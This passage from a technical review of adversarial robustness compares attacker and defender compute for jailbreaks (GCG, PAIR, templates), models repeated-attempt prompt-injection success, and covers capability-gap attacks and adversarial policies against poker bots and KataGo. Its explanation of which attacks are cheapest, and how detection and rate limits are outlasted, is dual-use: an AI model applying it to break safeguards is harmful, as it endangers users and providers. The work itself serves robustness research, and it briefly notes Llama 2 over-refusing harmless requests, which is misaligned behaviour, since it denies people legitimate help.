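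Which side uses less compute in total depends on how many successes the attacker wants and how much choice of input there is. The slope is less sensitive to these factors. Counting the attacker's compute for 50 inputs instead of one moves the whole line up on a logarithmic graph without changing its slope.

Howe and colleagues ran GCG separately on each input, which makes the attack strong but takes a lot of compute. An attacker may be able to reuse the same text on many inputs, or find it on a small model and then try it on a large one. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested the second method on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. GCG texts found on another model made it comply with 15% of harmful requests. That rate is low, but the attacker didn't need gradients from the target, so the same method could work on a model whose parameters are secret.

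### A higher curve for larger models

The slope describes what happens when a developer keeps training the same model. Howe and colleagues see another reason to be hopeful about the defender in how the whole curve shifts as models grow. Their graph for the spam task plots attack and defence compute as shares of pretraining compute, and the curves for larger models are further up and to the left. An attack on a larger model takes a larger share, and training it to the same robustness takes a smaller one. If this continues, they argue, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it, even if the slope for each model stays below 1.

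For example, a developer whose model has a slope of 0.5 must do four times as much adversarial training to double the compute an attacker needs. Switching to a larger model whose curve is twice as high also doubles the compute an attacker needs, if the share of compute used for adversarial training stays the same.

Gleave had been less optimistic in the 2024 talk, which covered earlier results from the same project. Doubling the training compute then appeared to double the compute an attacker needed, a slope of about 1. Gleave nevertheless called the balance "very offense dominated" and said it hardly changed with model size, because larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit. The published study found a less favourable slope for the defender but a more favourable trend with size. Both conclusions changed between versions, which is a reason not to extrapolate very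 far from either.

Every iteration of GCG runs the target model, so attacking a model ten times larger for 128 iterations takes about ten times as much compute. Canale's exponent gives a rough estimate that keeping that attack's success rate at 10% takes only about four times as much adversarial training compute, or between 2.6 and 6 times at the ends of the confidence interval. On this estimate, attack compute rises faster than adversarial training compute as the model grows, with a log-log slope of $\log 10 / \log 4 \approx 1.7$, compared with less than 1 for a single model.

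This calculation supports Howe and colleagues, but the attacker needs more compute here only because the larger model takes more compute to run. The attack still takes 128 iterations, so finding failures doesn't take more steps. An attacker who searches on a small model or writes attacks by hand avoids much of the extra compute.

The calculation also leaves out pretraining. Adversarial training uses well under 1% of the compute that pretraining does, so if we count both, the developer's total compute grows about tenfold, as the attacker's does, and the slope is close to 1. Leaving pretraining out is reasonable if the developer would have built the larger model anyway, but less so if someone proposes a larger model as a way to improve robustness.

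The largest adversarially trained models on the spam graph have 6.7 billion parameters. Leading models are far larger, and most of them generate text rather than choose between two labels. The trend may well continue, but these experiments can't show at what model size defence would take less compute than attack, or whether that would happen for open-ended tasks.

### Attacks that the training did not use

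A developer doesn't usually know which attack a model will face. Howe and colleagues tested the trained models in several situations that the inner search had not covered.

| Inner search | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 iterations, text at the end | GCG, 128 iterations, text at the end | Protection carried over at all sizes |
| The same | BEAST, text at the end | Protection carried over at all sizes |
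| The same | GCG, text inserted 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection, small ones much less |
| The same | GCG, text at the beginning | No size was reliably protected |
| RandomToken | GCG, text at the end | Small models improved somewhat, large ones less |

The first two results favour adversarial training. Neither a search twice as long as any used in training nor a different method, BEAST, undid the protection. BEAST adds 25 tokens instead of 10, so it has more texts to choose from, but it searches them less effectively than GCG. So $d$, the margin by which another attacker beats the training search, was evidently small for BEAST.

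The inserted text changes the threat model only slightly. The large models still benefited from their training when the hostile text came a little before the end, but some of the smaller models stopped improving on this test no matter how much more training they had. The effect of size also depended on the task. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model kept its protection on Spam but not on the harder Harmless task.

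When the hostile text came first, protection failed at every model size. The attack was still GCG with the same kind of text, moved from the end of the input to the beginning. Howe and colleagues ran this test only once per model, because changing the beginning of an input forces the model to recompute everything after it. The result is therefore less certain than the others, but it suggests that the models learned to handle strange text in particular places rather than strange text in general. A developer could add attacks at the beginning to the training, but only after anticipating them.

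Training with RandomToken, a weak search, shows how much the quality of the inner search matters. Training small models on random tokens lowered GCG's success rate against them from above 95% to below 75%, but large models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models had learned to handle inputs with unexpected endings, which the large models could partly do already. Canale found that no amount of defence compute in the range tested brought GCG's success rate against models trained this way down to the 10% target. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task.

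The offence-defence slope depends on the attack in the same way. Howe and colleagues report that it is even less favourable to the defender when the attack or threat model is new. A developer who measures the slope with the training attack will therefore overestimate how much protection each extra unit of compute adds against other attackers.

### The cheapest attack

An attacker with a choice of methods will generally use the one that works with the least compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three attacks on Qwen2.5 models that had been through ordinary safety training: GCG; PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request; and JailBroken, which wraps the request in one of eight templates, such as a role-play. They measured the average compute, in teraFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs), that an attacker would need for half of 200 kinds of harmful request to succeed.

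| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase from smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| JailBroken | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

With GCG, the attacker's bill grew even faster than the model, which was 14 times larger at the top of the range. A study using only this attack would conclude that size gives a lot of protection. But the templates cost about a seventeenth as much as GCG on the largest model and succeeded more often, with 94% of requests getting through within ten attempts compared with 73%. (The counts include a judge model of fixed size, which makes the cheaper attacks' costs look less dependent on the target's size than they are.)

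Real attackers can use the method that needs less compute, so the increase in GCG's compute hardly affects them. For the same reason, the curves that Howe and colleagues measured with GCG are best read as upper limits on the compute an attacker needs. Any effective attack that needs less compute would lower the curves and could change their slopes.

Extra safety training can also protect against one attack while making another easier. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had additional reinforcement learning for safety. PAIR's success rate within ten attempts fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. The templates' success rate barely changed, going from 86% to 83%. A single slope therefore can't summarise the effect of additional defence compute.

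### Spending defence compute on each answer

A developer can also use compute after the attack arrives, by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the tasks in the study. In many of the tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models used more compute on reasoning while the attacker's resources stayed the same.

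Defending with extra reasoning, unlike adversarial training, doesn't depend on the developer having found similar attacks in advance, so it may help against attacks that no inner search produced. It also fits the theoretical result of Gluch and colleagues, who constructed a task in which a defender can succeed only by doing extra computation after seeing the input.

However, the extra reasoning uses compute on every request, including the harmless ones. Running a model takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token, so 500 extra tokens of reasoning take about $10^{12}$ FLOPs for a model with a billion parameters. Over a billion requests, the total is $10^{21}$ FLOPs, about a hundred times the most compute that Howe and colleagues plotted for adversarial training. A developer could reduce this total by reserving long reasoning for suspicious requests, but would then need a reliable way to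 recognise them.

Longer reasoning helped most clearly on tasks with an unambiguous right answer, such as arithmetic, where the attacker was trying to make the model output something else. It did not reliably lower the attacker's success rate when the attacker was asking for prohibited content. Rules about such content leave room for interpretation, so an attacker can look for a wording that the rules arguably permit. A model that reasons about this wording for longer may still conclude that it should comply.

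Zaremba and colleagues also found attacks on the reasoning itself. Some inputs made a model reason less, which removed part of the defence. In other cases, a model spent unusually large amounts of compute on unproductive reasoning and was more vulnerable than when it spent the same amount usefully. An attacker who can influence how the model reasons can therefore reduce or waste the compute the developer meant for defence.

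## Measuring an attacker's strength by attempts, cost and skill

Compute is only one measure of how hard an attacker searches. Someone who attacks a model through a website may have plenty of compute but only a few hundred attempts before the provider closes the account. Someone else may have unlimited attempts but little skill at writing attacks. A defence that looks better on one of these measures can look worse on another.

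### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt on a model succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.001$, this is 0.1% for one attempt, 9.5% for 100 and 63.2% for 1,000. The attacker needs about 693 attempts for an even chance. (The same arithmetic applies to rare failures in ordinary use, where users supply the attempts without meaning to.)

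A reported attack success rate is usually an average over many cases, such as different harmful requests. Because $p$ varies from case to case, the average grows more slowly than the formula predicts. For example, if $p$ is 0.1 for half of the cases, 0.01 for a quarter, 0.001 for an eighth, and so on, the average success rate for one attempt is 5.3%. The table compares this mixture with a set of cases that all have $p = 5.3\%$.

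| Attempts per case | All cases equally hard | Mixture of easy and hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 42% | 35% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 67% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 84% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 92% |

In the mixture, 100 attempts break almost all of the easiest cases, and more attempts help only against the harder ones. Each further tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of cases that remain unbroken. This share follows a power law and is roughly proportional to $N^{-0.3}$, where $N$ is the number of attempts, since $10^{-0.3} \approx 0.5$.

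Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern in real attacks. They used data on 159 harmful requests from an attack that sends randomly altered versions of a request until one works. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. For most models, the average over all requests followed a power law instead. They proved that, under mild conditions, this happens exactly when the values of $p$ are distributed according to a power law near zero.

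The exception was Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so no very hard requests slowed the rise in the attack's average success rate, which was faster than any power law.

### Predicting large budgets from small ones

Testing a model with thousands of attempts per request takes a lot of compute. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the result from a smaller test:

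1. Make $n$ attempts at each request and count the successes.
2. Fit a Beta distribution to the counts. This is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with two shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It describes how $p$ varies between requests.
3. Use the fitted distribution to calculate the success rate for a larger number of attempts, $N$.

For large $N$, the predicted success rate is

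$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and the fraction is a constant. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a $p$ close to zero, so success grows slowly. (One remark in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its formulas are consistent.) The version that usually worked best starts from the success rate $R_n$ measured with $n$ attempts:

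$$1 - (1-R_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, if 100 attempts break 60% of requests and $\alpha = 0.3$, the formula predicts 80% for 1,000 attempts and 90% for 10,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge (the model that decides whether an attack worked). From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate for 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. In its worst case, the Beta method predicted 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. A simpler method, which estimates $p$ separately for each request and applies the formula for independent attempts, was off by 12.04 points. This method treats any request that withstood all 100 attempts as permanently safe.

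The Beta distribution is partly a mathematical convenience, but *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which studies repeated attempts at solving problems, gives another reason to use it. If the values of $p$ follow a power law near zero, their distribution among cases still unsolved after many attempts approaches a Beta distribution, whatever the shape of the rest of the original distribution. Its mean after $n$ attempts is $\alpha/(\alpha+n+1)$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, an attacker who has failed 100 times on a case has about a 0.3% chance of succeeding on the next attempt.

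A Beta distribution never gives a request a $p$ of exactly zero, so the method assumes that an attack eventually succeeds on every request, and it can't be used to tell whether some requests are safe from that attack. Feng and colleagues also checked predictions only up to 1,000 attempts. Each fitted $\alpha$ applies to one attack, model, judge and set of requests.

Their experiments also show that the number of attempts can change which attack is stronger. One attack uses a language model trained to write hostile text, and another randomly changes letters and capitals. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the trained attacker did better with one attempt. By 15 attempts, the random changes had overtaken it, and after 1,000 they had broken 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained attacker. The ranking can change because success on the first attempt depends mostly on the requests an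 attack breaks easily, while success after 1,000 attempts depends on how many requests it almost never breaks.

### Are attempts independent?

Some developers publish success rates for several numbers of attempts. The table uses such rates for prompt injection to check the formula.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Observed success | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
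| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |

The first three rows come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a developer's report on tests of a new model) for Claude Opus 5. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

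The formula overestimates success in every row, and for Opus 4.5 the error is far larger at 100 attempts than at 10. For Opus 4.6, it predicts that an attacker would reach a 78.6% success rate after about eight attempts, but the attacker needed as many as 200. Differences between cases can explain these overestimates even if the attempts on each case are independent.

Results for Claude Opus 5 show how large such differences can be. The security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker called Shade, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic reports that 0.56% of attempts in coding tasks succeeded, spread over 13 of 40 scenarios. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.54% succeeded, but all of these successes (about 15) came from one of 14 scenarios. If the 14 had been equally hard to attack, the formula predicts that about nine would have had at least one success. The success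 rate per attempt therefore may not show whether a model has one serious weakness or many slight ones.

Attempts on the same case may also influence one another. The random letter changes are independent by design, but an adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. The formula's estimate can then be too low.

Detection has the opposite effect. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make it more likely that someone notices the attacker. Suppose each failed attempt carries a probability $q$ that the provider blocks the attacker for good. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

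$$\frac{p}{p+q-pq}.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.01$, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being detected is about 9%, however many attempts they had planned. Without detection, 1,000 attempts would give a 63% chance. Detection can therefore add a lot of protection without making the model itself more robust. It helps less against an attacker who can spread attempts over many targets, for instance by sending the same email to a thousand people whose assistants will read it.

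Mistakes by the judge also accumulate over many attempts. If a judge wrongly labels 0.5% of harmless replies as harmful, a run of 100 harmless replies has a 39% chance of producing at least one false success. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) had judges assess the same attacks repeatedly. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, so this problem mainly affects the absolute success rates, though their test set was small.

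Few developers publish enough information for others to make these checks. VentureBeat compared four developers' spring 2026 documents and found that only Anthropic reported how injection success grows with repeated attempts.

### What an attack costs

Attempts also differ in how much compute they use. Ehghaghi and colleagues take this into account with risk-compute curves, which show how the share of harmful requests that an attack breaks, called the risk, grows with the compute spent. They construct a curve in three steps:

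1. Let the attacker make up to a set number of attempts at each request, stopping at the first success.
2. Record the risk and the average compute used per request, including the requests that did not break.
3. Repeat with larger limits, up to ten attempts, and join the points.

An attempt with a template requires only generating the model's reply and judging it. PAIR also uses compute to rewrite the request, and GCG uses much more for its gradient search.

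Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise a curve by its compute to 50% risk, which is the average compute per request at the first limit where the attack succeeds on at least half of the requests. This average includes failed attacks, so the compute per successful attack can be up to twice as high. GCG against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model uses about 400 teraFLOPs per request by this measure, and up to 800 per success.

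This measure rose about 20-fold for GCG between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models tested, but only 2.8-fold for the templates. All of these attacks still take little computing time. A GCG run on 200 requests took three to ten hours on one graphics processor, or roughly one to three minutes per request. The templates and PAIR took 9 to 18 seconds per request. Few attackers would give up over times this short, so the increases matter mainly if they continue for much larger models.

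A single threshold can also hide differences. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after each stage of its training. The table gives the success rates within ten attempts.

| Version of Tulu 3 | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After training on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 52% | 75% | 67% |
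| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% |

In the second row, neither GCG nor PAIR reaches 50%, so both have an infinite cost on this measure. Yet PAIR broke more requests and achieved about seven times as much risk per unit of compute. With a threshold of 40%, only PAIR's cost would have been finite.

The later stages of training also made the model easier to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks, and that the rewards in the last stage may have made refusing a lower priority. A developer who tested only the version in the second row would overestimate the released model's robustness.

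### Why one scale is not enough

Additional safety training of Qwen3-4B made PAIR less successful and GCG more successful. A single number for the model's resistance can't describe this change. If each attack had a single strength and success depended only on the difference between that strength and the model's resistance, training would have moved every attack's success rate in the same direction. The most successful attack also changed, from PAIR against the original model to the templates against the retrained one. Like the climbing and systematic searches in the twenty-switch model, these attacks are only partly ordered by strength.

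Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the result to the training data, which consisted of attacks in ordinary language. GCG produces strings of tokens that look quite different.

Even for PAIR alone, which model is more robust depends on the compute budget. PAIR did worse against the original model than against the retrained one when it had little compute, but better when it had more. For the templates, the compute needed to reach 50% risk on the retrained model also varied with the type of request, differing by a factor of about five between harassment and cybercrime.

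FLOPs also don't measure human work. Sending a template takes almost no compute, but someone had to invent it, and everyone else can copy it without repeating that work.

### The attacker's skill

In June 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) commented on 6,000 prompt-injection attempts that had all failed. Willison wrote that this didn't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would fail too. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 6,000 failures would imply, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 2,000 such attempts succeed. But this limit applies only to attempts of the same kind.

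Gray Swan's tests show how much skill can matter when the number of attempts stays fixed. The firm developed a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions then made 200 attempts at each of the same 40 coding scenarios, which were also the scenarios they had trained on. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives these success rates per attempt, for models that reason before answering and without additional filters against injections:

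| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Opus 5 was the second most robust of the four models against the earlier attacker but the least robust against the stronger one. A customer relying on the earlier results would have chosen Opus 5 over Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 was more robust against the stronger attacker.

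These figures describe the deployed systems more than the models. In the first test, other safety filters redirected some or most requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 for every model except Sonnet 5. In the second test, Opus 4.8 answered the request in every successful attack on Fable 5.1.

### The gap between attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied skill more systematically. They had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings, with 29 targets. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that the attackers wouldn't refuse to take part. The attackers used four methods modelled on human ones, such as rewording a request, using persuasion or leading up to it over several turns. For each pairing, the researchers recorded the success rate of the best method on 50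 harmful requests.

The measure of each model's capability was its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. More capable models were better attackers, and their average success rose almost linearly with their score. More capable targets were generally harder to break.

To combine the two, Panfilov and colleagues convert each score $s$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. The capability gap $\delta$ is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. For most targets, the attack success rate $\rho$ fits

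$$\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79,$$

where the two numbers are medians and individual targets vary. This gives an S-shaped curve. For an attacker that scores 62%, about as high as the best attacker in the study, it predicts:

| Target's exam score | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 31% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |

The curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family also predicted the results fairly well for Google's and OpenAI's reasoning models, which were not used in the fit. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't specific to one developer.

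Four early Llama models, the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, were much more robust than expected from their exam scores. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training, and Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Training can therefore protect a model from much more capable attackers, although the Llama 2 models may have been robust partly because they refused too much, since they sometimes refused harmless requests too.

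(Llama 3 8B was also the model that random letter changes broke on every request. It resisted skilled attackers unusually well for its capability, but not a very large number of unskilled attempts.)

### Robustness changes over time

Suppose an attacker and a target both score 62%, so the formula predicts a success rate of 31%. If the developer releases a new model that scores 85%, the same attacker's predicted success rate falls to 5%. If attackers instead switch to a model that scores 85% while the target stays the same, their predicted success rate rises to 80%. If both sides improve to 85%, the predicted rate is 31% again.

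A fixed attacker thus becomes less effective against newer models, and Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human testers will find fewer failures as models become more capable than the testers. They also recommend that developers re-test deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model, because a fixed model becomes more vulnerable to newer attackers.

The same effect can mislead a developer who uses a fixed attacker model as the inner search in adversarial training. As the developer's models improve, the fixed attacker finds fewer successful attacks, even if a newer attacker would find as many as before.

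### Is an exam a good measure of skill?

An exam score is easy to obtain and predicted attackers' success well in this study, but answering questions about chemistry or law is a different skill from persuading a model to break its rules. Success correlated most strongly with scores on the social-science parts of the exam, which include psychology, and less with scores on the scientific and technical parts. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on psychological insight. However, stronger models do better on almost every test, so the correlations can't establish which ability matters.

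The formula is also very sensitive near the top of the scale. When a target's score rises from 90% to 95%, the predicted odds of a successful attack fall by a factor of 3.6. A few ambiguous exam questions could account for much of a five-point difference in score.

Training a model to attack is a bigger problem, because it can make the model a far better attacker without raising its exam score. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this but add that attackers trained against one model have often done poorly against newer ones. In Gray Swan's tests, longer and more varied training raised Shade's success against Opus 5 from 2.7% to 90.9% of attempts, which the capability-gap formula would not have predicted.

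The forecast about human testers may also underestimate people, especially large groups who share what they learn. It assumes that a person is an attacker with an exam score of 89.8% who uses the same four methods as the language models, but people also invent new methods and reuse them on other requests. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues held, people succeeded on cases where the automated search had failed.

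### Trading attempts for skill

An attacker who lacks skill can often make up for it with more attempts. Feng and colleagues found that Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model trained to write attacks, reached a success rate of 84% against GPT-4.1-mini after 20 attempts. Random letter changes, which need no attacking model, reached 83% after 200 attempts, ten times as many.

Which of the two is more dangerous depends on what limits the attacker. A provider that blocks accounts after 20 suspicious requests will stop most of the random attacks but few of those by Jailbreak-R1. If the attacker runs a downloaded copy of the model, no provider can block further attempts, and the random method may be the better choice because it needs no compute to write attacks.

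## Training against attackers that learn: games and self-play

Developers can train the attacker along with the model, so that each improves in response to the other. A fixed attacker falls behind as the model improves. If co-training continued until no attacker could do better against the model than the current one, the loss found in training would equal the worst-case loss, and a later attacker with a larger search budget would gain nothing. Co-training therefore seems to avoid the limit that the attacker's search power places on robustness. Researchers have tested it most thoroughly in games, where success is easy to define and measure.

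### Best responses and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. A best response to a strategy is the opposing strategy that does best against it. Exploitability is how much a perfect opponent could gain against a fixed strategy, compared with perfect play on both sides. For a strategy $\pi$,

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma} v(\pi, \sigma),$$

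where $v(\pi, \sigma)$ is the average result of $\pi$ against an opponent $\sigma$, and $v^*$ is the average result when both sides play perfectly. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, both strategies then have an exploitability of zero.

Suppose someone plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, gaining an average of 0.1 points per round. This is the best response, so the player's exploitability is 0.1. A tester who tries only rock and scissors would miss this weakness, because rock breaks even and scissors loses an average of 0.1 points per round.

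A game strategy's exploitability is its worst-case loss, the most it can lose to any opponent. The amount a particular opponent wins against it is therefore a lower bound on its exploitability.

### A limited opponent in poker

The simplest form of two-player Texas hold'em has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and researchers can calculate exploitability exactly. The no-limit form, in which players choose the size of their bets, has more than $10^{160}$, far too many for an exact calculation. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, therefore built an opponent called local best response. It needs to know how the program under test would act with any hand, and plays like this:

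1. Keep a probability for each pair of private cards the program might hold, and update these probabilities after each of its actions using Bayes' rule.
2. For each possible bet, calculate how likely the program is to fold and how much the bet would win on average if it doesn't, assuming that nobody bets again.
3. Choose the action with the highest expected winnings.

Local best response plays by the ordinary rules, so on average it can't win more than a true best response. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, apart from statistical error in measuring them. How close the bound is depends on which bets local best response may consider and when. The table shows its winnings per hand in big blinds, where one big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets. Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in a 2016 competition. Full Cards takes every detail of the cards into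 account but plans for only a few bet sizes.

| Options for local best response | Slumbot | Act1 | Full Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, in all rounds | 0.52 | 0.41 | −0.42 |
| Also a pot-sized bet or all chips, in the last two rounds | 4.02 | 2.60 | −0.54 |
| 56 bet sizes, in all rounds | 0.76 | 2.43 | 1.61 |
| 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds | 3.76 | 3.30 | 2.40 |

A player who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand. These competition programs would lose over four times as much against their worst-case opponent. Their matches against each other did not reveal this weakness, since the top three programs finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another.

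A search can miss its target's weaknesses if it shares the target's assumptions. Local best response lost to Full Cards when restricted to the bet sizes Full Cards was designed for, but won heavily with other sizes. But more options don't always make a search better. With 56 bet sizes in all rounds, local best response won much less from Slumbot than when it only called until the last two rounds, because its short-sighted rule made it bet too early.

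### Learning a best response

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) replaced the hand-written rule with a trained opponent. Once one player's strategy is fixed, beating it becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Their attacker combines a neural network with a search that simulates the target's replies, and it can be used in almost any two-player zero-sum game.

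They compared it with local best response on three simple poker strategies whose exploitability they could calculate. The figures are in big blinds, summed over both positions at the table.

| Strategy | Exact value | Learned attacker | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Act at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Neither local best response nor the learned attacker is stronger overall. Local best response assumes that nobody will bet again, which is exactly right for an opponent who always calls. Beating a random player requires planning several moves ahead, which only the learned attacker does.

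Timbers and colleagues also attacked chess programs they had trained with the AlphaZero method, in which a program improves by playing against itself. The attacker learned to beat a version from early in training (after 50,000 steps) but no version from after 100,000 steps. The later versions were far from perfect, since even the final one couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think their attacker failed because it never won a game, so it had no successes to learn from. A learning attacker would have the same problem with the isolated failure in the twenty-switch model.

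Some learned attackers design whole training environments. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, in which a generator builds environments, such as mazes, for the agent in training. A second agent attempts the same maze, and the generator's reward is the regret, which is the second agent's score minus the first's. A generator rewarded whenever the first agent failed would learn to build impossible mazes, but with regret as the reward, it gets nothing for these because both agents fail. At a Nash equilibrium, the trained agent minimises its worst-case regret. If success and failure are also clearly separated and some strategy succeeds wherever success is possible, the trained agent will succeed in all those environments too. But training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Until it does,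 the measured regret depends on how good the second agent is, and the generator gets no reward for a solvable maze that neither agent can solve.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo, a Go program far stronger than the best human players, learned by playing against itself. This is a kind of co-training, because its opponent improves exactly as fast as it does. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, so one might expect a program this strong to have few exploitable weaknesses.

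Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers specifically to beat it. An attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could ask KataGo's network how it would respond in any position, but it couldn't see the parameters. Training began with early, weak versions of KataGo, so that the attacker won some games from the start, and moved on to stronger versions that searched further ahead. (KataGo considers possible continuations before each move, and the number of steps in this search is measured in visits.)

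The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the attacker won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against passing too soon, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They then trained a second attacker against the version with the new rule. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo plays well beyond human level, the attacker won 97% of games. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

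Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, or about 14% of KataGo's training compute by the original estimate and 10% by a later one. Amateurs easily beat the attacker, although it defeats KataGo, a program that beats professionals. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

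### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings, and later increased the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the existing attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker against the improved program for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

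Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others:

- **Iterated adversarial training.** Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. During KataGo's training, 18% of its games were against the attacker and the rest against itself.
- **A different network.** Until then, strong Go programs had used convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, in case the old design had caused the blind spot.

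The table gives the results for attackers trained against each program. Each attacker's training compute is expressed as a share of the program's own and includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker it started from.

| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Ring positions added, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
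| Ring positions added, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions added, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of iterated training | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
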